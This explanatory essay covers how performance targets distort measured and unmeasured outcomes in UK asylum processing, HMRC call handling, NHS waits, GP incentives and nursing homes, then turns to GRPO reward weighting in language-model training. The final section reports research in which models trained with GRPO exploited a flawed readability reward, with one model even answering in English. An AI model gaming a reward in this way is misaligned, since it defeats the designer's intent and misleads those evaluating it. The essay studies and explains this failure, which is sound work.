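The queue at the tribunal grew as the queue for initial decisions shrank. Ministry of Justice figures show that 7,601 appeals were waiting in June 2023. The Public Accounts Committee's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2026), a report by MPs, includes the ministry's evidence that 27,000 people were waiting in April 2024 and that appeals were taking nearly 60 weeks. By September 2025 the appeals backlog had reached 69,670, according to Particle.news' *Watchdog Flags Deepening UK Asylum Bottlenecks as Appeals Backlog Surges to 69,670*.

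The table adds the two queues together. The dates within each column do not always match, so the totals are approximate.

| | June 2023 | Dec 2023 (decisions), April 2024 (appeals) | Oct 2025 (decisions), Sept 2025 (appeals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an initial decision | 134,046 | 97,787 | about 58,500 |
| Waiting for an appeal | 7,601 | 27,000 | 69,670 |
| Total | about 141,600 | about 124,800 | about 128,200 |

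Between the first and last columns, the queue for initial decisions fell by 56 per cent and the total by about 9 per cent. After the end of 2023 the total rose slightly, because the appeals queue grew by more than the initial queue shrank. New claims kept arriving, so the total does not follow the same people, but it does show that the initial queue alone gives too favourable a picture.

The increase in volume alone, without poor decisions, could account for the first jump in appeals. An office that decides four times as many claims, refuses the same share and makes mistakes no more often should expect about four times as many appeals. Tuckett reports that initial decisions more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2023, while new appeals more than tripled, from about 8,000 in 2022-23 to well over 29,000 in 2023-24.

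Refusals later became more common. The Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* gives a grant rate of 67 per cent in 2023 for claims that did not involve sexual orientation, and 41 per cent in 2025 for claimants other than unaccompanied children. These groups differ, so the comparison is rough. The National Audit Office found that 68 per cent of refused claimants appealed in 2024-25. At that rate, a rise in refusals from 33 to 59 per 100 decisions would raise appeals from about 22 to 40, again without any fall in the quality of decisions.

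Part of the later backlog came from a change in the law, not from the pledge. The Illegal Migration Act 2023 barred the government from accepting claims from people who had entered the country illegally and required it to remove them. The plan to send them to Rwanda was not operating, so decisions on people who had arrived illegally since 7 March 2023 stopped from July 2023 to July 2024. The Home Office then had to decide those claims after all.

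The National Audit Office suggests that weak decisions by unsuitable recruits created more work for the tribunals. This is plausible, but Tuckett did not test it and called for more research. A test would compare how often tribunals overturn refusals with good and bad quality scores. For some years, the Home Office could not give its decision-making units the results of appeals because a new case management system did not supply them. Appeal results would also be an imperfect guide, because a refusal that was right when the caseworker made it can be overturned a year later. According to the National Audit Office, long delays make it more likely that claimants have built a life in the UK or that conditions in their home country have changed, and either can alter the outcome.

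It is much better established that pressure shifted to the tribunal. More refusals were bound to produce more appeals, and the tribunal had too few judges to hear them. The same rush also left more people with refugee status homeless and seeking help from councils, because they had to leave Home Office accommodation within 28 days. These effects would have occurred even if every decision had been perfect.

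### Following 5,000 claims to the end

Researchers can look beyond the separate queues by following a group of people who entered the system together. Someone who is refused at the first stage and then waits another year for a hearing still counts as waiting in such a study, although the first stage's statistics record the refusal as a finished decision.

The National Audit Office's *Four critical requirements needed for a fair efficient asylum system* traces what happened to 5,000 people who claimed asylum in January 2023. By September 2025, 35 per cent had received protection and about 9 per cent had left the UK after an unsuccessful claim. The other 56 per cent had no final outcome.

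Only a quarter of the unresolved claims, or about 14 per cent of the whole sample, were waiting for an appeal decision, and a few more involved new evidence. Nobody was taking forward the other unresolved claims, which made up 41 per cent of the sample.

The Independent reported that 1,369 of the 2,812 unresolved claims had been withdrawn, disqualified or suspended. The chief analyst at the National Audit Office (NAO) said the NAO counted them as unresolved because the Home Office did not know where the claimants were or what had happened to them. Treating those claims as closed would reduce the unresolved share from 56 to 29 per cent. Other claims remain open because the government cannot remove people who lack identity documents or whose countries will not take them back, and quicker decisions do not solve that problem.

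These claims came too late to be part of the legacy backlog. They may have waited longer because caseworkers were busy with older claims that counted towards the pledge, but the study cannot show this because it has no similar group from before the pledge for comparison. The National Audit Office presents the sample as an illustration of possible routes through the system.

The sample doesn't include costs for each person, so it can't show whether quick decisions saved money overall. The National Audit Office estimates that the Home Office and Ministry of Justice spent about £4.9 billion on asylum in 2024-25, including £3.4 billion on accommodation and support, £442 million on intake and casework, and about £102 million on appeals. People who would otherwise be destitute can keep their accommodation during an appeal, so moving someone from the queue for an initial decision to the queue for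 an appeal leaves the largest cost in place.

Spending on asylum support fell from £4.7 billion in 2023-24 to £4.0 billion in 2024-25. Faster decisions may have contributed, since people who receive protection stop needing Home Office accommodation. The Home Office also made better use of the rooms it was paying for, and the National Audit Office did not separate the two effects. Councils bear further costs for homelessness and social care. The £4.9 billion does not fully include these costs, and nobody has measured them well. The evidence shows that some costs moved to councils, but not whether the pledge saved public money overall.

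No single body was accountable for that wider total. *Asylum system lacks 'clear end-to-end leadership', MPs warn* (Markson, 2026) quotes the committee's finding that the departments had no shared framework for managing trade-offs between casework, appeals and accommodation. The Home Office could meet its target for initial decisions while the Ministry of Justice and the councils dealt with much of what followed. The government has since set up a board to make these trade-offs across departments.

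### Savings on the tax helpline

HMRC, the tax authority, was under pressure to save money. It had agreed efficiency targets in 2021, and the government raised them the following year. HMRC planned to move taxpayers to online services so that fewer staff could concentrate on people with complicated questions. The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024) compared the telephone service before the pandemic with that of three years later.

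| | 2019-20 | 2022-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered by advisers | 26.3 million | 20.5 million |
| Average time to handle a call | 11 min 24 sec | 13 min 48 sec |
| Advisers' time spent on calls | 5.0 million hours | 4.7 million hours |
| Callers' time spent waiting | 3.2 million hours | 7.0 million hours |

Advisers answered 22 per cent fewer calls, but each call took 21 per cent longer, so their total time on calls fell by only 6 per cent. Callers meanwhile spent 3.8 million more hours on hold, about 12 for every hour that advisers saved. If the smaller telephone service caused all of that extra waiting, the saving was worthwhile only if an hour of a caller's time was worth less than about a twelfth of an hour of an adviser's.

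The service got worse again the next year. In the first 11 months of 2023-24, callers who reached an adviser waited nearly 23 minutes on average, up from five minutes in 2018-19. HMRC answered 67 per cent of attempts to speak to an adviser, against a target of 85 per cent.

HMRC's budget includes advisers' wages but not the time callers spend waiting. In 2021-22, HMRC also stopped treating average waiting time as a priority metric for its telephone service, though it continued to publish the figure. It kept its target for answered calls but did not have enough staff to meet it. In January 2024, HMRC expected to be about 950 staff short of the number needed to meet its targets in the coming year, even if all its planned improvements worked.

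Some of the pressure on the telephones came from HMRC's effort to improve another metric, the speed of its replies to letters. Letters had piled up during the pandemic, and in 2021-22 HMRC answered only 45.5 per cent within 15 working days. It moved staff to deal with them, partly by closing the helpline for Self Assessment, the system for people who file their own tax returns, for three months in 2023. The closure freed 350 staff, and by early 2024 the share of letters answered on time had reached 76 per cent. With a fixed number of staff, HMRC had to answer fewer calls to answer more letters, at least in the short run.

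Closing a helpline can also raise the percentage of calls answered on the remaining lines, because people who cannot call no longer count as failed attempts. HMRC expected its reported performance to improve for this reason, and because fewer people would call about their letters as staff worked through them. HMRC also played recorded messages that directed callers to its website, and sometimes ended the call afterwards. Nearly a third of calls ended after such a message in 2023-24. HMRC did not know how many of those people solved their problem online, and only 28 per cent of callers who heard a message were satisfied with the service.

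Some of the savings also turned into costs elsewhere in HMRC. Its permanent frontline workforce fell by 16 per cent between 2019-20 and 2023-24, but HMRC hired enough temporary staff to limit the overall fall to 9 per cent. A temporary worker costs about as much over a full year as a permanent one. To pay for more temporary staff in 2023-24, HMRC took £20 million from its transformation programme, which was meant to modernise the service. Outside HMRC, organisations that give tax advice faced more demand when the helplines closed.

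### Did the cuts create more calls?

The National Audit Office describes a "declining spiral" in which cuts caused delays and mistakes, which led to more calls. HMRC uses "failure demand" to mean calls that result from its own errors and delays, from people chasing progress or from taxpayers' mistakes. It estimated that such calls made up 72 per cent of the total in 2023-24, up from 65 per cent in 2018-19.

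The share of these calls can rise even while their number falls. If simple questions move online, problems make up more of the calls that remain. HMRC received about 45.4 million calls in 2019-20 and 36.5 million in 2023-24. If the 65 per cent share still applied in 2019-20, these calls fell from about 29.5 million to 26.3 million. Some delays must have caused repeat calls, since at least 13 per cent of all calls in 2023-24 were from people chasing progress. But the call totals do not show that the cuts made the problem grow.

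Longer calls could mean that advisers had become less efficient, that only the difficult questions were left, or that people who finally got through raised several problems at once. Staff sickness was a third higher than in 2019-20. Growth in the number of taxpayers, by contrast, explains little, since HMRC estimated that it added only 1.9 per cent to calls and letters over two years.

The large number of avoidable calls suggests that HMRC could have shortened waits and saved money at the same time by fixing the causes. About 9 per cent of calls in 2023-24 reached the wrong team and had to be transferred, and HMRC still relied heavily on post, which made it harder for people to check progress. But HMRC planned staff cuts before it knew how far online services would reduce the demand for calls. The National Audit Office advised it to make such cuts only after the benefits had appeared.

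Poor service might have cost HMRC tax revenue, but this is unproven. The tax lost because people failed to take reasonable care rose from £8.1 billion in 2019-20 to £10.7 billion in 2021-22, though losses from honest mistakes stayed fairly stable. HMRC's own research, reported in 2018, found no evidence that bad telephone service made people less likely to comply, but waiting times had not yet reached their later levels.

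In March 2024, HMRC announced that it would close the Self Assessment helpline for half of every year, but it abandoned the plan a day later after an outcry. *HMRC gets £51m to improve helplines* (Williams, 2024) reports that the Treasury provided the extra £51 million that May, within hours of the audit's publication, to help HMRC get back to answering 85 per cent of calls to advisers. But a tax institute pointed out in Tax Journal's *Taxpayers let down by poor HMRC customer service says NAO* that HMRC's customer service teams still had to find at least £116 million of new savings that year. The institute thought the new money would only slow the cuts.

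## Do the other measures always suffer when one is targeted?

The auditors who examined the asylum system and the tax helpline had no similar service without the same pressure for comparison. Health researchers have sometimes had one, because England, Scotland and Wales have run their hospitals under different rules since 1999. In their studies, and in others of family doctors and nursing homes, some untargeted outcomes got worse after a target was introduced, others held steady, and in one case fewer patients died.

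Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, distinguish two ways a target can do harm. In *effort substitution*, staff do less of the work that nobody measures. For example, a clerk might skip checks to decide more claims, which produces a real gain in speed and a real loss elsewhere. In *gaming*, staff make the measured result look better than it is, for example by backdating a decision. This makes the reported gain false but need not take any time from other work. A target can also produce a real improvement that helps other outcomes too.

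### Hospital waits across the United Kingdom

In 2001 the English health department began publishing annual star ratings for NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror". Each rating drew on about 50 kinds of targets, including a small set of key targets, and managers who missed them risked losing their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not publish such ratings or directly penalise poor performance.

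In March 2003, English hospitals reported almost no patients who had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission. In Scotland such patients made up 10 per cent of the waiting list, in Wales 16 per cent and in Northern Ireland 22 per cent.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared the change in England with the change in Scotland over the same years, which removes anything that affected both countries alike. England's limit fell in steps from 18 months in March 2001 to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland's limit was 12 months until 2003-04, but its hospitals faced no comparable penalty for missing it. The comparison therefore tests the effect of enforcing a limit more than the effect of having one.

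The targets cut the average English wait by 13 days, and the longest waits by considerably more. Hospitals also carried out more planned treatments. The researchers found no apparent reduction in emergency treatment or length of stay, and no sign that hospitals reordered patients on the list to meet the limit. Quality of care did not fall, and on some measures it rose. The researchers found that hospitals had removed or suspended some patients from the waiting list, which stopped their waiting time from being counted, but saw no harm to health from this.

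Propper and colleagues expected little change in emergency treatment because hospitals have little control over how many emergency patients arrive, so that result is not very informative. Their quality measures are a harder test, since hurried treatment could easily have made those worse.

Wales provides a second comparison. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) reports that England and Wales had similar policies, hospital structures and resources before 2001, and afterwards differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that failed. LSE, where Bevan works, reports that by 2002 waits had fallen in England and risen in Wales. This supports the finding that enforcement shortened waits, but not the finding that other care was unharmed.

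National averages can also hide serious harm in one clinic. Bevan and Hood describe a large hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital's incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher. This is a clear case of effort substitution, because new and returning patients compete for the same clinic hours. But 25 patients are far too few to show up in national outcomes for England.

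Graham Cookson of the Office of Health Economics found broader evidence that another measure can suffer. In data for 161 English trusts, shorter average waits were associated with higher readmission rates, which may mean that some patients left hospital too early. This is weaker evidence about cause than the comparison with Scotland, because hospitals can differ on both measures for other reasons, such as how ill their patients are.

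### Spikes at the limit

When a target sets a threshold, results tend to cluster just inside it, which economists call *bunching*. Both false records and real work to meet the target can cause bunching, and the two look alike on a chart.

A 1996 target required English ambulance trusts to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999-2000 some trusts managed only 40 per cent. It became a key target for the star ratings in 2002-03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust achieved nearly 70 per cent. Inspectors then found evidence that a third of trusts had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. The number of responses normally falls gradually as times get longer, but Bevan and Hood show a "corrected" pattern with a spike at eight minutes. Faster driving is an unlikely cause, because it would shorten all journeys, not just those that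 would have taken between eight and nine minutes.

Trusts had other ways to improve the percentage. The share of emergency calls that they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, and the rules did not make clear when the clock should start. Some trusts allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns. This could get ambulances to more patients in time without any false records, but people in the countryside would wait longer. The national improvement therefore came partly from false records, partly from moving effort from one group of patients to another, and probably partly from faster driving and better planning. Nobody audited the figures systematically enough to say how much each contributed.

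The four-hour limit on stays in hospital emergency departments produced a much milder spike. The share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in spring 2004, even though more people were coming. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Doctors also reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while performance was being measured. Patients who came during that period were treated faster, but the figures were misleading about the rest of the year.

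Patient surveys provide a check on hospitals' own records. In 2002-03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially dealt with 90 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients in a survey reported stays that short. Two years later the official figure was 96 per cent and the patients' figure 77 per cent. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but they had no target to meet, and their figure rose by eight points. Waits therefore probably fell, even if the official percentages were too high.

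Kelman and Friedman examined all 155 hospital trusts in England between 2003 and 2006. They found large improvements in emergency waits and no evidence of the side effects that critics had predicted. The cases in Bevan and Hood came from inspections, inquiries and doctors' surveys, so both accounts can be right if the abuses were real but not common or harmful enough to show up across the country. Three years after publishing the evidence of gaming with Hood, Bevan (2009) argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that they had not, and that they had brought real improvements.

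*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) provides the strongest evidence of a benefit beyond the target. It studied the four-hour limit using records of 15 million visits between 2011 and 2013. By then, the penalty for missing the target was more than twice the average revenue from an emergency patient, according to NBER's summary of the study, *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. Hospitals had installed systems that tracked each wait and hired staff to alert doctors as four hours approached. Visit lengths bunched heavily at four hours.

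The target applied to every English emergency department, so there was no outside comparison group. Bunching methods instead use the visits that a limit barely affects to estimate what the others would have looked like without it. On this estimate, the target cut waits by 21 minutes and mortality by 14 per cent among affected patients. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them. The death figures came from national records, as NBER notes, and false entries for when patients left could not have lowered them. If the estimate of what would have happened without the limit is sound, much of the spike in departures just before the limit must therefore reflect real changes in care.

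Writing for VoxEU, an economics website, the researchers give two reasons to think that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved these patients. The target shortened waits by different amounts for patients of different severity, but raised their chance of admission about equally. When wards were crowded, it led to fewer extra admissions but shortened waits just as much. Across these groups, larger falls in mortality went with larger falls in waits, not with more admissions. The researchers acknowledge that these comparisons do not prove causation, so the fall in deaths is better established than the reason for it.

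### Family doctors paid for some kinds of care

The Quality and Outcomes Framework, introduced in 2004, made up to a quarter of UK family doctors' income depend on quality indicators, such as the share of diabetic patients with a recorded blood pressure. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) followed 23 activities that the scheme paid for and 19 that it did not, in 148 English practices. The scheme began everywhere at once, so the researchers had no practices outside it for comparison. Instead, they projected the trend from the three years to 2002-03 and compared it with what doctors did.

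The table separates measurement, such as testing cholesterol, from prescribing, which includes vaccination. The figures are percentage points.

| Activity | Above or below trend, 2004-05 | Above or below trend, 2006-07 | Actual change, 2004-05 to 2006-07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement, rewarded | +14.5 | +3.9 | +1.9 |
| Measurement, unrewarded | +0.3 | −5.6 | +6.3 |
| Prescribing, rewarded | +4.3 | +2.9 | +2.6 |
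| Prescribing, unrewarded | −0.9 | −1.7 | +1.2 |

Doran and colleagues conclude that the gains in rewarded care seem to have led to small losses in unrewarded care. But unrewarded care didn't get worse in absolute terms. After the first year, unrewarded measurement rose faster than rewarded measurement, and it counts as a loss only because its earlier trend was even steeper. In 2000-01, for example, practices had a blood glucose record for 25 per cent of patients with high blood pressure. By 2006-07 they had one for 78 per cent, below the 91 per cent projected from the earlier trend.

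So the finding depends on whether such a steep climb would have continued. Doran and colleagues adjusted for the 100 per cent limit on rates, and when they used the first two years to predict the third, the errors were small. That test covered only one year ahead, whereas the final projection runs four years ahead from three data points. In a reply to critics, they agreed that a trial would have been preferable, but defended their method as the best available without a control group.

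The timing is also hard to explain by a simple shift of effort from unrewarded to rewarded care. Rewarded measurement jumped in the first year, so unrewarded care should have suffered most then, but the shortfall appeared only later. One possible reason is that much of the early jump took little effort. Five of the six largest increases were in recording whether patients smoked, and some doctors may have started writing down the answers to a question they already asked. Such records are accurate, but care improves less than the figures do.

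*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 studies of the scheme. Rewarded care was typically 6.1 points above trend after one year, across 83 indicators, but only 0.7 points above it after three years, across 72. Care that was never rewarded was 1.9 points below trend after three years. This last figure comes from the same 19 activities that Doran and colleagues studied, so it does not independently confirm their findings.

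The review does weaken the case for harm in another way. If rewarded care also slid back towards the old trend, something may have slowed improvement in general, such as practices running out of patients who were easy to reach. The gap between rewarded and unrewarded measurement, 9.5 points in Doran and colleagues' third year, is still good evidence that payment affected what doctors did. But it doesn't show how much of the difference was a gain in rewarded measurement and how much was a loss in unrewarded measurement.

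Ho and colleagues also report all three processes within this scheme. Patients said it became slightly harder to see the same doctor, which fits effort substitution. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of the year, and were at the payment target, which suggests gaming. Some studies found that doctors also gave more advice on smoking to patients for whom they earned nothing extra. By the third year, hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent had fallen 7.7 per cent compared with admissions unrelated to the scheme, though other health policies may have contributed.

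If paying for some kinds of care draws effort away from the rest, the unrewarded care should recover when the payments stop. Scotland ended all payments under the scheme in 2016 while England continued, so *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) had the control group that was missing in 2004. Ho and colleagues found that care typically dropped 12.8 points below its expected level three years after the payments for it stopped. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (Matias, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) found that health checks for people with serious mental illness changed immediately, both when payment ended and when it returned. But the only figures on never-rewarded care in Ho and colleagues' synthesis come from the start of the scheme, so they cannot show whether that care recovered after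 payments stopped.

### Nursing homes and factories

In the United States, the Nursing Home Quality Initiative published nursing homes' scores for some aspects of care but not others. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that scores then improved for the published aspects and deteriorated for the unpublished ones. The homes did not appear to cut staff or other resources that affect quality, so they seem to have redirected effort without reducing it.

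The policy started in six pilot states before the others. Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* uses this to compare homes already under the policy with homes that were not, and published scores with unpublished ones. Nonprofit homes shifted towards the published aspects of quality as much as for-profit homes did. If nonprofit staff care more about the work itself, this fits the earlier result that dedicated workers move as much effort as indifferent ones when the pay for one task rises.

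Nursing homes supply many of these data themselves, so they could have falsified them. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of nursing-home ratings, considers false reporting a strong possibility but has no direct evidence of it. However, falsifying the published scores would not explain why the unpublished scores in Lu's study got worse, which suggests that homes moved effort from the unpublished measures to the published ones.

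Two recent studies show that effort can also shift from one time to another. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that American nursing homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached. Patients' survival followed the same pattern, so the extra effort made a real difference. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (2025) reports strong responses to an inspection in several core areas of care, nearly all of which dropped as soon as the inspection was over. Several aspects of care can therefore improve together when an inspection is expected and decline together afterwards. A researcher who measured them all just before an inspection would wrongly conclude that nothing had suffered.

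The cleanest test of effort substitution is *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, an experiment by Hong, Hossain and colleagues with 126 workers in Chinese factories. A per-piece bonus raised quantity but lowered quality. Because the researchers controlled the bonus, the result does not depend on projecting a trend or finding a similar country. However, the job was a simple one in which making each piece faster left less time to make it well.

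### Do substitutes and complements explain the difference?

The two-task calculation makes a prediction only where someone can tell the sign of *k* (positive for substitutes, negative for complements) beforehand from how people do the work. Anyone who works out the sign from the result can explain every result, for example by classing follow-up eye appointments as a substitute for new ones and patients' survival as a complement to speed.

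The eye clinic and the factories pass that test. In both places the two tasks clearly competed for the same hours, so substitution was predictable before anyone saw the figures, and it occurred.

The emergency departments are different because the theory concerns effort, while survival is an outcome. Suppose each unit of effort on speed adds *b* to survival, and each unit of effort on careful treatment adds 1. An extra unit of effort on speed takes *k* units away from careful treatment, so survival changes by *b* − *k*. If *k* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.8, survival improves by 0.3 even though the tasks are substitutes. The fall in deaths therefore doesn't show that the tasks were complements. Nor could anyone have predicted it from the theory alone, because *b* could have been small, or even negative if haste led to mistakes. Gruber and colleagues call the effects "unexpected" in their subtitle.

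Flu vaccination is a fairer test. The family doctors' scheme paid for vaccinating patients with certain diseases but not others. A practice that has already ordered the vaccine and set up a clinic can presumably vaccinate a few more patients with little extra work, which would make the two tasks complements. In Doran and colleagues' figures for the third year, vaccination was above trend for all four rewarded groups, by 2.6 points (coronary heart disease) to 10.4 points (chronic lung disease). For the unrewarded groups, it was 5.2 points below trend for congestive heart disease and showed no clear change for chronic kidney disease. The unrewarded groups therefore did not show the expected benefit, although the advice on smoking did spread to patients outside the scheme. Perhaps practices invited only the patients on their paid lists, but this is again an explanation made up after seeing the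 results.

The hospital waiting lists are the hardest case to interpret. English hospitals treated more planned patients without any measurable loss elsewhere, which could mean either that the tasks hardly interfered with each other or that hospitals had slack or enough new resources for both. Propper and colleagues proposed another explanation before presenting their results. When nearly everyone agrees that a service needs to improve, a prominent target may give staff a shared purpose, so that they work harder without neglecting other patients. Their findings are consistent with this idea, but they did not compare a popular target with an unpopular one. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how hospital staff spent their hours before and after the targets were introduced.

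## Why does training follow the reward whose scores vary most?

In GRPO, a widely used training method, the reward whose scores vary most between outputs has the most influence on what the model learns, even if the designer gave every reward the same weight. Anyone who has the scores can calculate how much influence each reward has.

### From scores to training

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, explain that an older method called PPO keeps four models in memory at once. One of them, the value model, estimates how well an output is likely to score. GRPO does without it and compares outputs to the same prompt with each other:

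1. The model writes several outputs to one prompt.
2. Each output gets a score from every reward, and the program adds its scores together.
3. The program subtracts the group's average total from each output's total.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the totals, which gives the output's advantage.
5. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the push.

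The method also limits the size of each update and often penalises drift from the original model. If every output to a prompt has the same total, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards for that prompt. According to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), the division in step 4 acts as a step size that adapts to each prompt. The model can therefore learn as much from a prompt whose totals differ by hundredths of a point as from one whose totals differ by whole points.

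Suppose a model translates a sentence into Japanese four times. One reward measures accuracy, the other measures readability, and the two have equal weight.

| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Total | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, easy to read | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.60 | +1.18 | +2.00 |
| B: accurate, hard to read | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | −0.78 | 0.00 |
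| C: inaccurate, easy to read | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | +0.78 | 0.00 |
| D: inaccurate, hard to read | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | −1.18 | −2.00 |

The accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the readability scores have one of 0.25. GRPO makes C more likely and B less likely, so the model learns to give up accuracy for readability. *Normalising* a reward means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives all rewards the same spread. If the program normalises each reward before adding them, B and C get the same total.

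GRPO's calculation is correct, since C does have a higher total than B, but that total treats a tenth of a point as equally valuable on both scales. If the designer intended this, C is the better translation and GRPO should favour it. But if the designer chose equal weights only because both goals seemed equally important, the weighting is a specification failure.

### Why spread determines influence

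Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove the general rule. Call the rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and let R be their total, with standard deviation σ. The advantage A is R minus its average, divided by σ. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number do not change a correlation, so each reward correlates with the advantage exactly as it does with the total:

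corr(Rᵢ, A) = cov(Rᵢ, R) / (σᵢσ)

The covariance of Rᵢ with the total is its own variance, σᵢ², plus its covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, those other terms are zero, and

corr(Rᵢ, A) = σᵢ² / (σᵢσ) = σᵢ / σ

If the two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 25) = 5.10. The first reward's correlation with the advantage is then 1/5.10 = 0.20, and the second's is 5/5.10 = 0.98. Training therefore reinforces outputs almost entirely for doing well on the second reward. If the program normalises both rewards first, each has a standard deviation of 1 and their sum has a standard deviation of √2, so both correlations are 1/√2 = 0.71.

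The arithmetic is the same as when publication scores decided the dean's ranking of the faculty. By the psychologists' formula, the first reward has an effective weight of 1/26 and the second has 25/26. Unlike the dean's ranking, which only describes people, an advantage changes the model that produces the next set of outputs.

The proof assumes an unlimited number of outputs per prompt. For a real group of four or eight outputs, the same formula holds with the group's own standard deviations and covariances, which vary by chance from one group to the next.

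When two rewards are negatively correlated, training can lower the one whose scores vary less. Suppose the rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have a correlation of −0.5, as they might if easier wording often loses part of the meaning. The reward with the standard deviation of 1 then has a correlation of −0.33 with the advantage, so training pushes it down. With these spreads, that happens whenever the correlation between the rewards is below −0.2. If both rewards are normalised first, each has a correlation of 0.5 with the advantage, and neither reward's correlation with the advantage can be negative, however the two rewards are correlated.

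A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division in step 4. Ichihara and colleagues show that this leaves the correlations unchanged, because the division only scales every advantage within a group by the same factor.

MO-GRPO normalises each reward before adding them together. It was first tested on a simple simulated task with 50 possible actions and three rewards. Random noise gave the rewards very different spreads, with standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the rewards with less spread slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. However, the same action had the best average score on all three rewards, so the task involved no trade-off between them. The test shows that a noisy reward can slow or prevent improvement on less noisy ones even when they all favour the same action.

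### Translations that were no longer Japanese

The translation experiment is closer to real use. Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models, each with about 3 billion parameters, to translate English into "easily readable" Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, which scored accuracy, and jReadability, which scored how easy the Japanese was to read. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained version.

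| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Judge's win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
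| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

With GRPO, readability rose and accuracy fell in all three models. Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote some of its translations in English, one of which scored 0.99 for readability. Sarashina's scores also fit the proposed mechanism, since readability varied more than accuracy throughout training. Sampling more outputs per prompt made the imbalance worse. Going from two outputs to six raised Sarashina's readability under GRPO from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowered its accuracy from 0.67 to 0.64.

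Sarashina's accuracy did not have to fall for its readability to improve. MO-GRPO raised both scores above those of the untrained model, and its accuracy of 0.69 was close to the 0.70 that the model reached when accuracy was the only reward. There may still be a trade-off at higher levels of readability, because no method matched GRPO's readability without losing accuracy.

The English answers also reveal a flaw in the readability score, which gave high marks to text in the wrong language. A similar experiment in Chinese separates the effect of this flaw from the effect of the scores' spread. The untrained Llama model failed to write Chinese in 14.7 per cent of its answers. GRPO raised that share to 68.7 per cent, while MO-GRPO cut it to 5.6 per cent. When the researchers added a large penalty for answers in another language, the share fell to 1.2 per cent with GRPO and 0.6 per cent with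 MO-GRPO. The judge's win rates were then almost the same, at 71.5 per cent for GRPO and 74.0 per cent for MO-GRPO, so adding the penalty worked nearly as well as balancing the rewards. Most of the damage in Chinese therefore depended on both the flaw in the score and the score's large influence on training.

MO-GRPO often raised the two scores only slightly. For Llama, both rose by 0.02 or less. Qwen's scores hardly changed, yet the judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred its new translations 88.8 per cent of the time. The judge must have been responding to something that neither reward measured, and without human readers it is hard to know whether the translations were better. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on automatic judges and did not test real tasks with three or more objectives.

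To save computation, they also tried estimating each reward's average and spread once, before training, and rescaling with those fixed numbers. This prevented the imbalance almost as well as MO-GRPO. They conclude that using a sensible scale matters more than recalculating it for every group, though fixed numbers can make training unstable when the new texts differ from those used for the estimates.

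### Different scores, same advantage

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) identifies a second fault, using an example with two outputs and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. In one group, the first output earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the second output earns both, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the outputs advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of outputs.) Liu and colleagues argue that an output that earns both rewards should get stronger reinforcement than one that earns only one.

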